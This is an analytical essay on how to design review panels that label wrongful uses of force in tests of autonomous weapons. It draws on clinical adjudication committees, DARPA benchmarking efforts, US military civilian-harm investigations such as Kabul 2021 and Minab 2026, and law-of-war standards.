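# Adjudication panels for labeling outcomes of lethal-force tests

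## What an adjudication panel does and why a lethal-force test needs one

An adjudication panel is a group of reviewers who classify individual events under fixed rules. Medical researchers use these panels to decide, for instance, whether a patient in a drug trial had a heart attack. In a weapons test, the panel decides which uses of force were wrongful. Panels are most needed for autonomous weapon systems, which under Pentagon Directive 3000.09 are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

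Before fielding such a weapon, a commander would want to know how often it uses force wrongly and whether soldiers doing the same job would do better. Answering either question requires an error rate, which is the number of test runs in which force was used wrongly divided by the total number of runs. Counting the total takes no judgement, but somebody has to decide which uses of force were wrong.

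No armed force appears to have published a procedure for a panel that labels the outcomes of lethal-force tests. But militaries investigate strikes after the fact, clinical trials use committees to classify medical events, and psychologists have studied how groups of experts reach judgements. Anyone setting up a panel for weapons tests has to draw on this work, so the case for any particular design rests on analogy rather than a record of use.

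### What a test settles and what it leaves open

An engagement is one test run in which the system or crew could fire on a person or object, even if neither does.

Simulation can produce thousands of engagements without hurting anyone. On a live range, testers use real vehicles and sensors against surrogate targets, such as dummies, remote-controlled cars or role-players at whom the weapon fires only electronically. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports one trial in which four uncrewed ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. In both settings, the testers know far more than the investigator of a real strike will, because they wrote the scenario.

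In an invented example, a man at a checkpoint lifts a long tube, which is a surveyor's tripod, out of a van. The system under test fires and, in the simulation, kills him. The simulator's log records that he was a civilian, what he was holding, how far away he was and when the weapon fired, and no one disputes these facts.

The log is still not enough to determine whether the engagement was wrongful. Suppose it was dusk, the tube appeared on camera as a dark bar a few pixels wide, and the man swung it towards the soldiers at the barrier, who had been warned an hour earlier of a rocket attack from a van. Many experienced soldiers would have fired. Now suppose instead that the camera had a clear view of three folding legs for four seconds before the shot. The same civilian is dead in both cases, but a fair reviewer could reach opposite conclusions about them. An engagement might also be wrongful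 when the result looks like a success, for example if the tube was a rocket launcher but the system fired before its sensors had registered anything except a man and a van.

"Wrongful" therefore needs a narrow meaning. An engagement is wrongful if it breached the standard written in the panel's charter; a bad outcome alone is not enough. The charter is a document, fixed before the first case, that sets the panel's question, membership, evidence and voting rules. The standard is a legal matter, but roughly, firing must have been reasonable given what the system could sense at the time. The panel's final classification of an engagement is called its label, which can be wrongful, not wrongful or unresolved.

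The tripod case comes from a test campaign, also invented, with 8,000 engagements by the system and 2,000 by human crews, all in the same scenarios. The system's failure rate is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. Including human crews also makes the panel's job harder, because reviewers have to hold software and people to the same standard. If a reviewer needed half an hour per engagement, reviewing all 10,000 twice would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The panel would be hard to manage without a screen, a first check by software or staff that flags engagements for it to review.

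### The workflow of a clinical endpoint committee

The closest working model is the clinical endpoint committee, a group of physicians who decide whether a reported event in a trial meets its definition, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. Rooney (2020), in *Clinical Adjudication Committees*, a training guide from Boston Medical Center, recommends at least three experts. She considers a committee necessary when the endpoint is subjective, when it has several components or when clinical practice varies between trial sites, and a waste of money when the endpoint is objective, as with death or pregnancy. By her criteria, a lethal-force test needs a panel to decide whether shooting the man with the tripod was wrongful, but not to establish that he died or that he was a civilian.

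The work starts with a charter. In a clinical trial, the charter defines the endpoints, lists the documents reviewers will see, and sets out how cases reach them and how they resolve disagreements. For a weapons test, it would define a wrongful engagement instead of a heart attack. The documents would include the rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority stating when force may be used, within the limits of the law of war. Fixing all this early matters because testers who write the standard after watching the tripod run will be tempted to make it looser or stricter to suit that run.

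Rooney then has the reviewers practise on example cases. If they disagree too often, the organizers can tighten a definition or change how much data each reviewer gets. A weapons panel could do the same with a few dozen engagements and leave them out of the final count.

Reviewers receive a case file, which contains the evidence about one engagement. In a drug trial, a coordinator might assemble laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For the tripod, the file would hold the sensor recording up to the moment of the shot, the system's own classification of the tube, the orders in force and a plan of the checkpoint. Blinding means withholding facts that could bias a reviewer, above all which system or crew acted. A drug trial can often do this by removing the name of the treatment. A weapons test has to withhold more, because a software log and a gunner's account of the same scene look so different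 that either could reveal who or what acted.

Two reviewers, perhaps a military lawyer and a former checkpoint commander, then read the file separately and each record a label. If they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, Rooney's procedure brings in a third adjudicator, and if the three still differ, they hold a consensus meeting. A weapons panel has three labels, so three reviewers can each choose a different one, and the charter has to say what happens then. One option is to have the original pair discuss the case first and let the panel's chair break the tie if they still disagree. Rooney's guide does not include a chair's deciding vote, so whoever writes the charter must decide whether to add one. A coordinator tracks how often reviewers disagree with one another and with their own earlier labels, and calls for more training if they disagree too often.

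The analogy is weak in one respect. Cardiologists deciding whether a patient had a heart attack apply a definition that rests on a physical fact, whether tissue was damaged, while reviewers deciding whether an outcome was "wrongful" have only the standard and their reading of it. Clinical practice is also less settled than it looks from outside. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (2015), a white paper from a meeting that the US Food and Drug Administration co-sponsored, found no widely accepted academic or industry standard for structuring these committees. Rooney cites a 2009 review of 314 randomized trials, of which only 33.4% reported their adjudication methods, and she acknowledges that researchers disagree about the committees' value. A weapons test can safely borrow the practice of writing down rules and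 keeping records, but it needs other evidence that the resulting labels are correct.

### What weapons testers do now

The largest public effort to score the conduct of autonomous weapons is a research program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk technology. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (DARPA, 2024), the call for proposals, set out 24 months of work in two phases to develop a benchmark for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a weapon is to act in it. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the project "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether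 it was possible.

DARPA's call touches on the labeling problem but does not solve it. Engineers judge a classifier with a confusion matrix, a table that counts its correct and incorrect answers, and DARPA hoped that similar tables might one day count "ethical" true and false positives. To fill in such a table, someone must first decide the right answer for every case. The call provides for an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications, which would review the tested algorithms' performance "from a human vantage point" in each round. DARPA does not describe how the group's members would vote on a single engagement.

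DARPA defines repeatability, one of the program's measures, as the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level, with a target of 68% in the first phase and 95% in the second. But its worked example counts matching scores, whether or not they are correct. If 30 of 50 similar scenarios return the same score, repeatability is 60%. By that count, a benchmark that wrongly excused every shooting of a man with a tripod would have 100% repeatability.

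DARPA also conceded that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up. It accepted this limit because it wanted to study how weapons reason about an engagement, not how well they detect objects. A panel will find it harder to separate reasoning from detection. If the simulator draws the tripod more sharply than a real camera would, reviewers will blame the system for ignoring detail it would never have had in the field.

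In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also funded by DARPA, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues leave the central legal judgement to a human. On their scale, a 0 means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal. A lawyer from the Judge Advocate General's corps, the military's legal branch, defines minimal legal compliance, which scores a 1. Higher numbers are percentage improvements over that baseline, and added letters mark conduct beyond what the law demands, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian casualties. Their example is a drone that finds an enemy convoy inside an authorized kill zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. They score the scenario's difficulty and the weapon's capability before the simulation starts, and the weapon's behavior while it runs, over many variants.

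The lawyer sets a baseline, and software applies it to the variants. This takes little of the lawyer's time and treats similar cases the same way. But legal opinions diverge on the variants. If the taxi is closer or the apartment building is full, the lawyer who set the baseline might want to reconsider. Arkin and colleagues describe no step in which anyone reviews the variants.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how far software alone can get in evaluating an autonomous system. The paper credits DARPA funding without naming the program, but its contributors' institutions largely match the team that Kitware (2024) announced for its $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. The researchers broke the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) down into 135 observables, each with a pass mark. To pass a vehicle-detection check, for example,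 a drone must detect the vehicle in half of the camera frames that show it. They then ran a simulated search drone through 215 scenario configurations. It classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it did badly at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

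That useful finding didn't require a panel, because a rule against marking targets near bystanders leaves little to interpret. No one has a comparable standard for how closely a tube must resemble a weapon. The scores also don't convert into a failure rate. In the paper's worked example, a run in which the drone passes every check scores 30, while a run in which it fails the easiest check scores 50. The failure appears only in a separate confidence figure, which drops from 100% to 66%.

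Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), of the University of New South Wales, make the best argument against using people at all. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, they hold that human judgement on every choice inside a large simulation is infeasible and would defeat the purpose of running one. They want people to design the ethical measures beforehand and pick from a short list of options afterwards. In between, software weights each measure by how much it varies. If casualties stay high in every scenario, casualties do little to separate the options and should therefore weigh less. This is a defensible way to rank plans, given their assumption that a commander has already approved the measures. It would be perverse to label engagements this way, since a weapon that killed civilians in every run would make civilian deaths count for least. The 10,000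 hours above support the objection about workload, but it applies to review inside the simulation loop. A panel can read its files after the runs have finished, and only the ones that a screen has flagged.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025 for government test teams, puts organizational roles and responsibilities outside its scope. It acknowledges that requirements do not describe ethical actions in ways that testers can check empirically, and that there are no established standards for testing the five AI principles. The data problems it lists include complex scenarios "without established correct solutions". The nine methods it recommends for ethics include assurance cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is fit for use) and task-by-task certification, but not a panel of human reviewers.

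Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* that a simple accuracy score cannot show whether a system respects proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Callahan, who works for Scale AI, a company that builds such evaluations, would instead test whether the system "correctly" recognizes a strike as excessive. But that test needs an answer key, and the people who write it must decide which strikes are excessive, just as a panel would.

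### Two ways to mislabel an engagement

A panel can make two kinds of error. A false wrongful label is given to an engagement that did not breach the standard. For example, reviewers might condemn the shot at dusk because they cannot set aside their knowledge that the tube was a tripod. A missed wrongful engagement is one that breached the standard but that the panel labels not wrongful, as would happen if reviewers cleared the version in which the tripod's legs were in plain view.

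The effect of these errors depends on how common wrongful engagements are. Suppose that 40 of the system's 8,000 engagements truly breached the standard, a rate of 0.5%. If the reviewers identify all 40 but also mislabel 1% of the other 7,960 as wrongful, they add about 80 false cases, and the reported rate is 1.5%, three times the true rate. If 2,400 engagements had been wrongful, the same 1% error rate would have raised the reported rate only from 30% to 30.7%.

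By contrast, missing one in ten wrongful engagements lowers the reported rate by a tenth, however rare they are. But when they are rare, the counts are small, and a few misses can change the rate substantially. At a rate of 0.5%, the human crews' 2,000 engagements would include ten wrongful ones, and a panel that missed three of them would report 0.35%. If the panel caught all 40 of the system's wrongful engagements, those three misread files would make the crews appear safer than the system.

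## How armed forces investigate strikes, and what the record shows

Armed forces already examine their own uses of force and decide whether something went wrong, so their investigations are the closest precedent for a panel's judgments. The United States has published its procedures in detail, and outside researchers have read hundreds of the resulting reports.

The US system has two levels. A civilian harm assessment establishes whether an operation killed or injured civilians or, in some cases, damaged their property. An investigation examines how that happened and sometimes whether anyone was at fault.

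### The civilian harm assessment

The rules for assessments are in Instruction 3000.17, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). It was still the official procedure in 2026, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025. (The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since that year.)

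Each US combatant command, such as Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has a staff group called a civilian harm assessment cell that assesses reports of civilian harm. The cell collects these reports from military units, journalists, aid groups and the public. A usable report includes a date, a time, a place, and some indication that people were harmed and that US forces may have caused it. If any of this is missing, the cell asks the sender for it.

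The cell, or a unit that the commander picks, then checks the report against records of US operations around that time and place. It can recommend stopping there if nothing matches; otherwise, the full assessment begins. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part. The assessors must consider all reasonably available information, including from outside the government, and decide whether US forces "more likely than not" caused the harm. They write up their result, their sources, a summary of the evidence and any lessons, and recommend further investigation if they see a need.

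The commander or a designee approves the report. Under the instruction, approval means the assessors did the work properly and their result fits the evidence they documented. A commander who is not satisfied can return the report with guidance, give the job to another command or order an investigation. The listed options do not include rewriting the result. The command must reopen the case or start an investigation if new information could change the result or if there are serious doubts about it.

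These rules are sensible, but the ban on people who took part in the strike applies to the assessors and not to the commander who approves their report. That commander may have been in overall charge of the operation.

Assessors also decide a different question from a panel. The Department of Defense says that civilian harm does not in itself indicate a breach of the law of war. In the tripod case, assessors would establish only that a civilian had been killed, which a tester already knows from the log. Assessors who find credible information that someone broke the law of war must report it up the chain of command, and if they find signs that a crime caused the harm, they must stop and notify criminal investigators.

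Ramming Chappell (2024) describes one such warning from before the instruction existed. It concerned the 2019 bombing of a crowd at Baghuz, Syria, during the campaign against Islamic State. The military initially put the dead at about seventy, most of them women and children. An Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a potential war crime, which triggered a legal duty to investigate, but no investigation followed. A four-star general reviewed the strike only after the press reported it in 2021, and he found no breach of the law of war.

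### The Army's administrative investigation

The Pentagon relies on each service's rules for investigations. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) report in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that recent joint operations have most often used Army Regulation 15-6, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (Department of the Army, 2016).

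The regulation offers three procedures. A preliminary inquiry assesses how serious a problem is and identifies the witnesses. A single investigating officer, sometimes with assistants, conducts an administrative investigation. A board of officers follows formal rules and can hold a hearing for a "respondent", a person whose conduct is in question and who may have counsel and challenge the choice of members. Board members deliberate and vote, and those who disagree can write a minority report. Unless another rule dictates the procedure, the appointing authority, usually a commander, chooses between an investigation and a board, and must take legal advice first. The choice depends on factors such as how serious and complex the matter is and whether someone deserves a hearing.

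The appointing authority also sets the questions. Since the 2016 revision, someone may not appoint an investigation if they are likely to become a witness, have an actual or perceived bias about a potential subject, or have an actual or perceived conflict of interest in the outcome. Every investigation and board must have a designated legal adviser, and a lawyer reviews the finished report.

The investigating officer must weigh the evidence on all sides, make findings that the evidence supports and, where appropriate, recommend action. The report goes to an approval authority, often the commander who ordered the investigation. That authority can reach a different conclusion from the officer's. The regulation also has a procedure for requesting reconsideration.

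The Army's safeguards are strongest at the start, when someone chooses the investigator, and weaker at the end. This makes sense for discipline, because commanders answer for their units and need the last word. But it would be a serious flaw in a test, where a program's future may depend on the failure rate.

### How thorough the investigations were

*In Search of Answers* is the most detailed outside study of these investigations. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, produced it with Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute between 2017 and 2019. They analyzed 228 reports of military investigations into alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and interviewed current and former officers, US officials and people from civil society.

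*Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, the team's summary in Just Security, reports that investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the incidents (about 49 of the 228) and visited the site in only 16% (about 36). Many relied entirely on military records and military witnesses. Some instead asked witnesses to come to another location or had local partners collect photographs. Investigators rarely explained why they had not taken these steps, but commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

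Priyanka Motaparthy, a co-author of the study, told The Intercept (2020) that investigators who ignore physical evidence risk underestimating an attack's impact or failing to understand what it hit. The investigation of an airstrike that killed more than 100 civilians in Mosul's al-Jadida neighborhood supports her point. The military sent 12 investigators, who spent several weeks on the case and learned that dozens of civilians had been sheltering in the building's basement. Neither the US forces nor their Iraqi partners had known this, and Just Security's contributors point out that internal records would never have revealed it.

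These percentages measure how much work investigators did. The study cannot establish how many of their findings were wrong, because nobody has an independent, verified account of the 228 incidents. An investigator with clear video of an empty field may not need to visit it, and some sites were too dangerous to reach. The sample also ends eight years before Instruction 3000.17 was issued. Still, officials who approve investigations with unexplained gaps are not checking the evidence closely.

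### When missing evidence counts as a negative answer

McNerney and colleagues studied the same system in an independent assessment that Congress required and the RAND Corporation carried out with CNA, another research organization. They interviewed more than 80 people, including military planners, government officials and staff of nongovernmental organizations, and examined assessments, investigation files and strike data, some of it not public.

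Researchers found that the US military in practice required stronger evidence to accept a casualty report than its official standard of "more likely than not". Aircraft cameras often cannot show who is inside a building, yet when military footage showed no civilian casualties, officials often concluded that a report of them was not credible, even if US forces had hit the building named in the report.

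McNerney and colleagues give the example of a strike on a school in Raqqa, Syria, on March 20, 2017. US forces believed that 30 Islamic State fighters were using the building. The military judged subsequent reports of civilian deaths not credible because it had no photo or video evidence of the deaths. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and that only a few had survived. The military changed its finding after Human Rights Watch gave it this evidence. In several other cases, the military reversed its findings after it found more of its own footage.

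A test panel would make the equivalent error if it labeled an engagement not wrongful because the recording failed. Suppose the camera's log cuts out four seconds before the shot at the man with the tripod. The tripod's legs may have come into view during those seconds. If reviewers count the gap in the system's favor, they will miss wrongful engagements, and more of them for whichever side has the poorer records. Human crews may well leave fewer records than software does, which would make the crews look better in the comparison than they should.

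Outside information corrected many official counts. A 2018 Joint Staff review, cited by McNerney and colleagues, found that external sources had first reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Outside estimates were still far higher. For the first two years of the campaign against Islamic State, Just Security gives an official figure of 152 civilian deaths and a count of at least 1,500 civilian casualties by Airwars, a monitoring group. The two counts used different sources and methods, so the size of the gap is not evidence of which was more accurate.

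McNerney and colleagues also found that investigations varied in quality. Some files lacked the information needed to determine what caused the harm, a problem that reviewers had reported in 2010 and 2018. Investigators also treated incidents as unrelated. In their detailed investigation of the mistaken 2015 US strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for example, they did not recognize that many of the causes had also been present in earlier strikes. Reports tended to stay with the lawyers, and even the units involved usually never saw the results.

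### Three strikes in Yemen

The Pentagon's report on 2025 applies the current rules. Central Command concluded that three airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025 had more likely than not harmed civilians, and it put the total at 153 killed and 243 injured. No one interviewed witnesses or visited the site in any of the three cases because, according to the Department of War, the area was contested. The assessors used US intelligence, imagery and open sources instead. The department still considered that it had "a significant amount of reliable information" about each strike.

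Central Command acknowledged the deaths, but the report has mistakes that a second reader should have caught. For the strike near Saada, its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while the text below has 47 killed and 68 injured. The report's total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure, and if the text is right, the total is 132. The report also states that the "involved unit" did not conduct interviews or site visits, although the instruction bars anyone directly involved from assessing the strike. This could be loose drafting, but a reader cannot tell who did the assessment.

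The total is also provisional, because as of February 1, 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen that nongovernmental organizations had reported. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the total leaves out people killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that year. The department reported no civilian casualties from its operations in that region and referred readers to the legal definitions of "civilian" and "combatant". A panel's failure rate would depend just as much on its definitions, however carefully its members examined each file.

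The same report gives a better example from Somalia, where Africa Command reopened its assessment of an April 1, 2018 airstrike near El Burr in 2025 after receiving information from civil society groups. The command had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child. Its staff re-examined the footage with new methods, did more interviews and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The correction came seven years after the strike and was possible only because the command had kept the footage.

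### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Senior officers at first defended the strike, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". Journalists then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews, and in mid-September Central Command admitted it had made a mistake. The defense secretary ordered a further review by a senior officer from outside the command, and the task went to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general.

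Said reported in November 2021 that the deaths resulted from errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the analysts had decided that the Toyota belonged to an attacker, they saw ordinary stops and packages as preparations for a bombing. Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge such assumptions.

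He found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He considered the strike an honest mistake and left any discipline to commanders, who punished no one. The drone's video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

Said's legal finding is open to dispute. Someone could accept every fact in his account and still call the strike unreasonable, because eight hours of surveillance should have revealed the truth. A test panel would need to know whether its standard excuses an honest mistake made under pressure, and whether software can make that kind of mistake.

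The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* recounts how the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's capacity to prevent civilian harm after the Kabul strike. By February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eliminated most of that capacity, cutting several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one.

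### Minab, February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US target data still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

According to the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters anonymously that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. They said investigators found a series of preventable failures. Satellite images had shown changes to the site for almost a decade. One analyst had noticed them by 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had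 little time to check each one. Some relied on Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software, to flag stale intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected it to. None of the remaining civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These details are plausible and specific, but few sources support them. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other press accounts credit the same Bloomberg reporting, so they don't independently confirm what the officials said.

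The investigation into the Iran school strike began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, describes it as independent and notes that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered the investigation, heads Central Command, which fired the missiles. An outside investigator would have no loyalty to the command, but whoever appoints the investigator still sets the questions. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

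The Pentagon has not released a report on the Iran school strike. For months, officials described the report as nearly complete, while the Pentagon says the investigation continues. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to release nothing before the elections, though they had made no final decision on timing. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of its completion. That provision is weak because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete.

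A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission concluded that US forces at Minab had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

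The mission and the officials largely agree that the intelligence was old, that there were visible signs of a school, and that there was no adequate check. Unlike the mission, the officials described causes without giving a legal conclusion. Nobody can compare the two inquiries' reasoning while the Pentagon withholds its report.

Minab also raises a problem for tests of autonomous weapons. According to the published account, the missiles went where planners had sent them, and the error was in the data. An autonomous system could similarly attack a school because its outdated map marks the building as a barracks. A panel might clear that engagement if it considers only what the system could sense, but might not if it counts the map as part of the system. The charter has to specify which approach applies before the panel reviews any cases.

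### The case for the military's approach

The simplest good argument for the system is speed. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), written by people who worked on the instruction, points out that commands cannot assess every incident separately in large-scale combat. The instruction therefore lets them choose the scale of an assessment, from a single strike to a long series of operations. Quick assessments became common during the campaign against Islamic State because reports were arriving faster than officers could investigate them. A more thorough procedure that was slow enough to reach only a tenth of the cases might well have missed more than the quick assessments did.

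Secrecy also has a real purpose, because publishing a full file could expose an intelligence source or reveal how US forces choose targets. The Department of War argues that its assessors can use planning data and intelligence that outsiders never see, and that press reports alone may be incomplete or wrong. That argument is a fair reason not to assume that the higher count is correct, although the Raqqa case shows that military information can be incomplete too.

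One defense of these procedures is that they exist to help forces learn, not to tally outcomes. A pilot who expects punishment has a reason to say less. McNerney and colleagues note that most civilian casualties caused by US forces were accidents, or deaths that commanders had accepted as proportionate, and that the stigma of an investigation does not help anyone learn from them. But several investigations recommended discipline, so the apprehension McNerney and colleagues found among military personnel was reasonable.

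The system has a mixed record as a way of learning. In Afghanistan, analysts reviewed batches of investigations between 2009 and 2012, looked for common causes and helped commanders change tactics. McNerney and colleagues credit this work with lowering the number and rate of civilian casualties. Their source is an earlier study by Larry Lewis, a co-author of their report, so the credit comes partly from someone who took part in the work. McNerney and colleagues also found that nobody did the same kind of trend analysis in later campaigns.

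These arguments carry different weight in a test campaign. Speed matters much less, because reviewers are not under fire and can examine the files later. Secrecy matters about as much as before. Learning remains valuable, and an investigator can teach the force something by finding the cause of a single strike. To calculate a failure rate, however, testers must label every engagement in the sample by the same method. Commanders investigate the cases they consider serious or complex, so dividing the number of adverse findings by the number of strikes would produce a figure with little meaning.

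### What a test panel should copy and avoid

Legal advice from the start is the easiest practice for a panel to copy. The Department of the Army requires a legal adviser for every investigation, and a panel should have one before its first case. The adviser should answer questions in writing and send every answer to all the reviewers. If one reviewer asks whether the soldiers' warning about a rocket attack is relevant to the shot at the tripod, the other should get the same reply. Otherwise, the two may disagree only because they understood the law differently.

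Reviewers should also put their findings in writing, because a later reader would learn almost nothing from a bare label of "not wrongful." They should list the evidence they relied on, connect it to the standard, and note what was missing and why. Just Security's contributors asked the military to make investigators explain why they had not interviewed witnesses or visited a site. A panel would similarly record, for example, that the camera failed or that the crew's radio traffic was never saved.

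The panel's members and the person who appoints them should come from outside the organizations with a stake in the result. In the Kabul review, the investigator came from another part of the military, and the command that had carried out the strike did not appoint him. In a weapons test, the program office and the manufacturer benefit if the system has a low failure rate, and the unit that supplies the human crews may not want software to outperform its soldiers. None of them should appoint reviewers, set the questions or approve the labels.

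A panel should not copy the practice of using a single investigator. One officer may do excellent work, but there is no way to know whether a second would have reached the same conclusion. Rooney's pair of independent reviewers would show whether two people agree, which is worth the extra hours even in a large campaign.

The hardest problem is making findings checkable when much of the evidence is classified, but even partial disclosure helps. In December 2026, the Associated Press obtained a heavily redacted Army report on an Iranian drone attack that had killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. The report also included sworn statements from soldiers, so readers could see that some of these statements conflicted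 with the Army's conclusion.

If a panel cannot publish its files, a second group of reviewers with security clearances could label the engagements in a random sample of them without seeing the first panel's answers. The organizers could then publish the rate of agreement without revealing any sensor data. An official who doubts a label should be able to return the file with written reasons, as a commander can return a civilian harm assessment, but not to change the label. If the reviewers then change it, both versions and the official's reasons should stay on record.

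## Defining the question and the standard of proof

A charter has to break the question of whether an engagement was wrongful into smaller questions, which reviewers answer on a ballot. If it asks only the broad question, each reviewer will answer a slightly different one. One may consider whether a man carrying a tripod looked like a fighter, another whether the system should have waited, and a third whether anyone broke an order. Their votes could still be counted, but it would be unclear what the total measured.

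Most of these questions come from the law of war. That law binds people and not machines, as Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, points out in *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025), a post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute. A panel therefore cannot find that software broke the law, but it can ask whether a person who fired in the same circumstances would have broken it.

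### The legal tests and the orders in force

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. It appears in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) cites a Red Cross commentary that describes the rule as the foundation of the written laws of war. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts distinction as binding custom. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting, such as by aiming a rocket at a checkpoint, loses protection from attack while doing so.

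Soldiers can rarely be certain whom they are looking at. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires them to presume a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called this a legal duty in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023). In the manual's 2015 edition, the Pentagon had denied that any such presumption existed.

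Some doubt does not rule out an attack, however. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, describes a person near a road with digging tools who may be about to bury a bomb, or may be a farmer going to work. Schmitt cites the test from the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. Nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. In the tripod case, a reviewer would ask whether a reasonable attacker could have believed that the man was about to fire a rocket.

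The ballot should ask reviewers what a reasonable soldier *could* have believed rather than what one *would* have done, because "could" leaves room for reasonable soldiers to disagree. Suppose 100 trained soldiers watch the dusk recording and 40 of them fire. Reviewers will probably condemn the shot if the ballot says "would", because most soldiers held back, and clear it if the ballot says "could". Legal sources support both wordings. The test in a manual on air and missile warfare is whether the doubt would have made a reasonable attacker abstain. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the judges in Radovan Karadžić's 2019 appeal asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed.

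Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to avoid hitting the wrong target and to limit harm to civilians. Under Article 57 of the protocol, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. An attacker who checks properly and still makes a mistake has complied with this duty.

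Sari divides verification into four steps, any of which could go wrong at the checkpoint. The system must gather information, which might mean pointing a better camera at the tube. It must judge how reliable that information is, and a bar a few pixels wide is weak evidence. Someone must have decided which people are lawful targets, and "anyone carrying a tube" would be a bad definition. Finally, the system must confirm that the man it is about to shoot is the man it checked, not someone who has stepped out from behind the van. The ballot question is whether there was "another check, or a less harmful option, that was practically possible and that any reasonable attacker would have taken," such as a loudspeaker warning.

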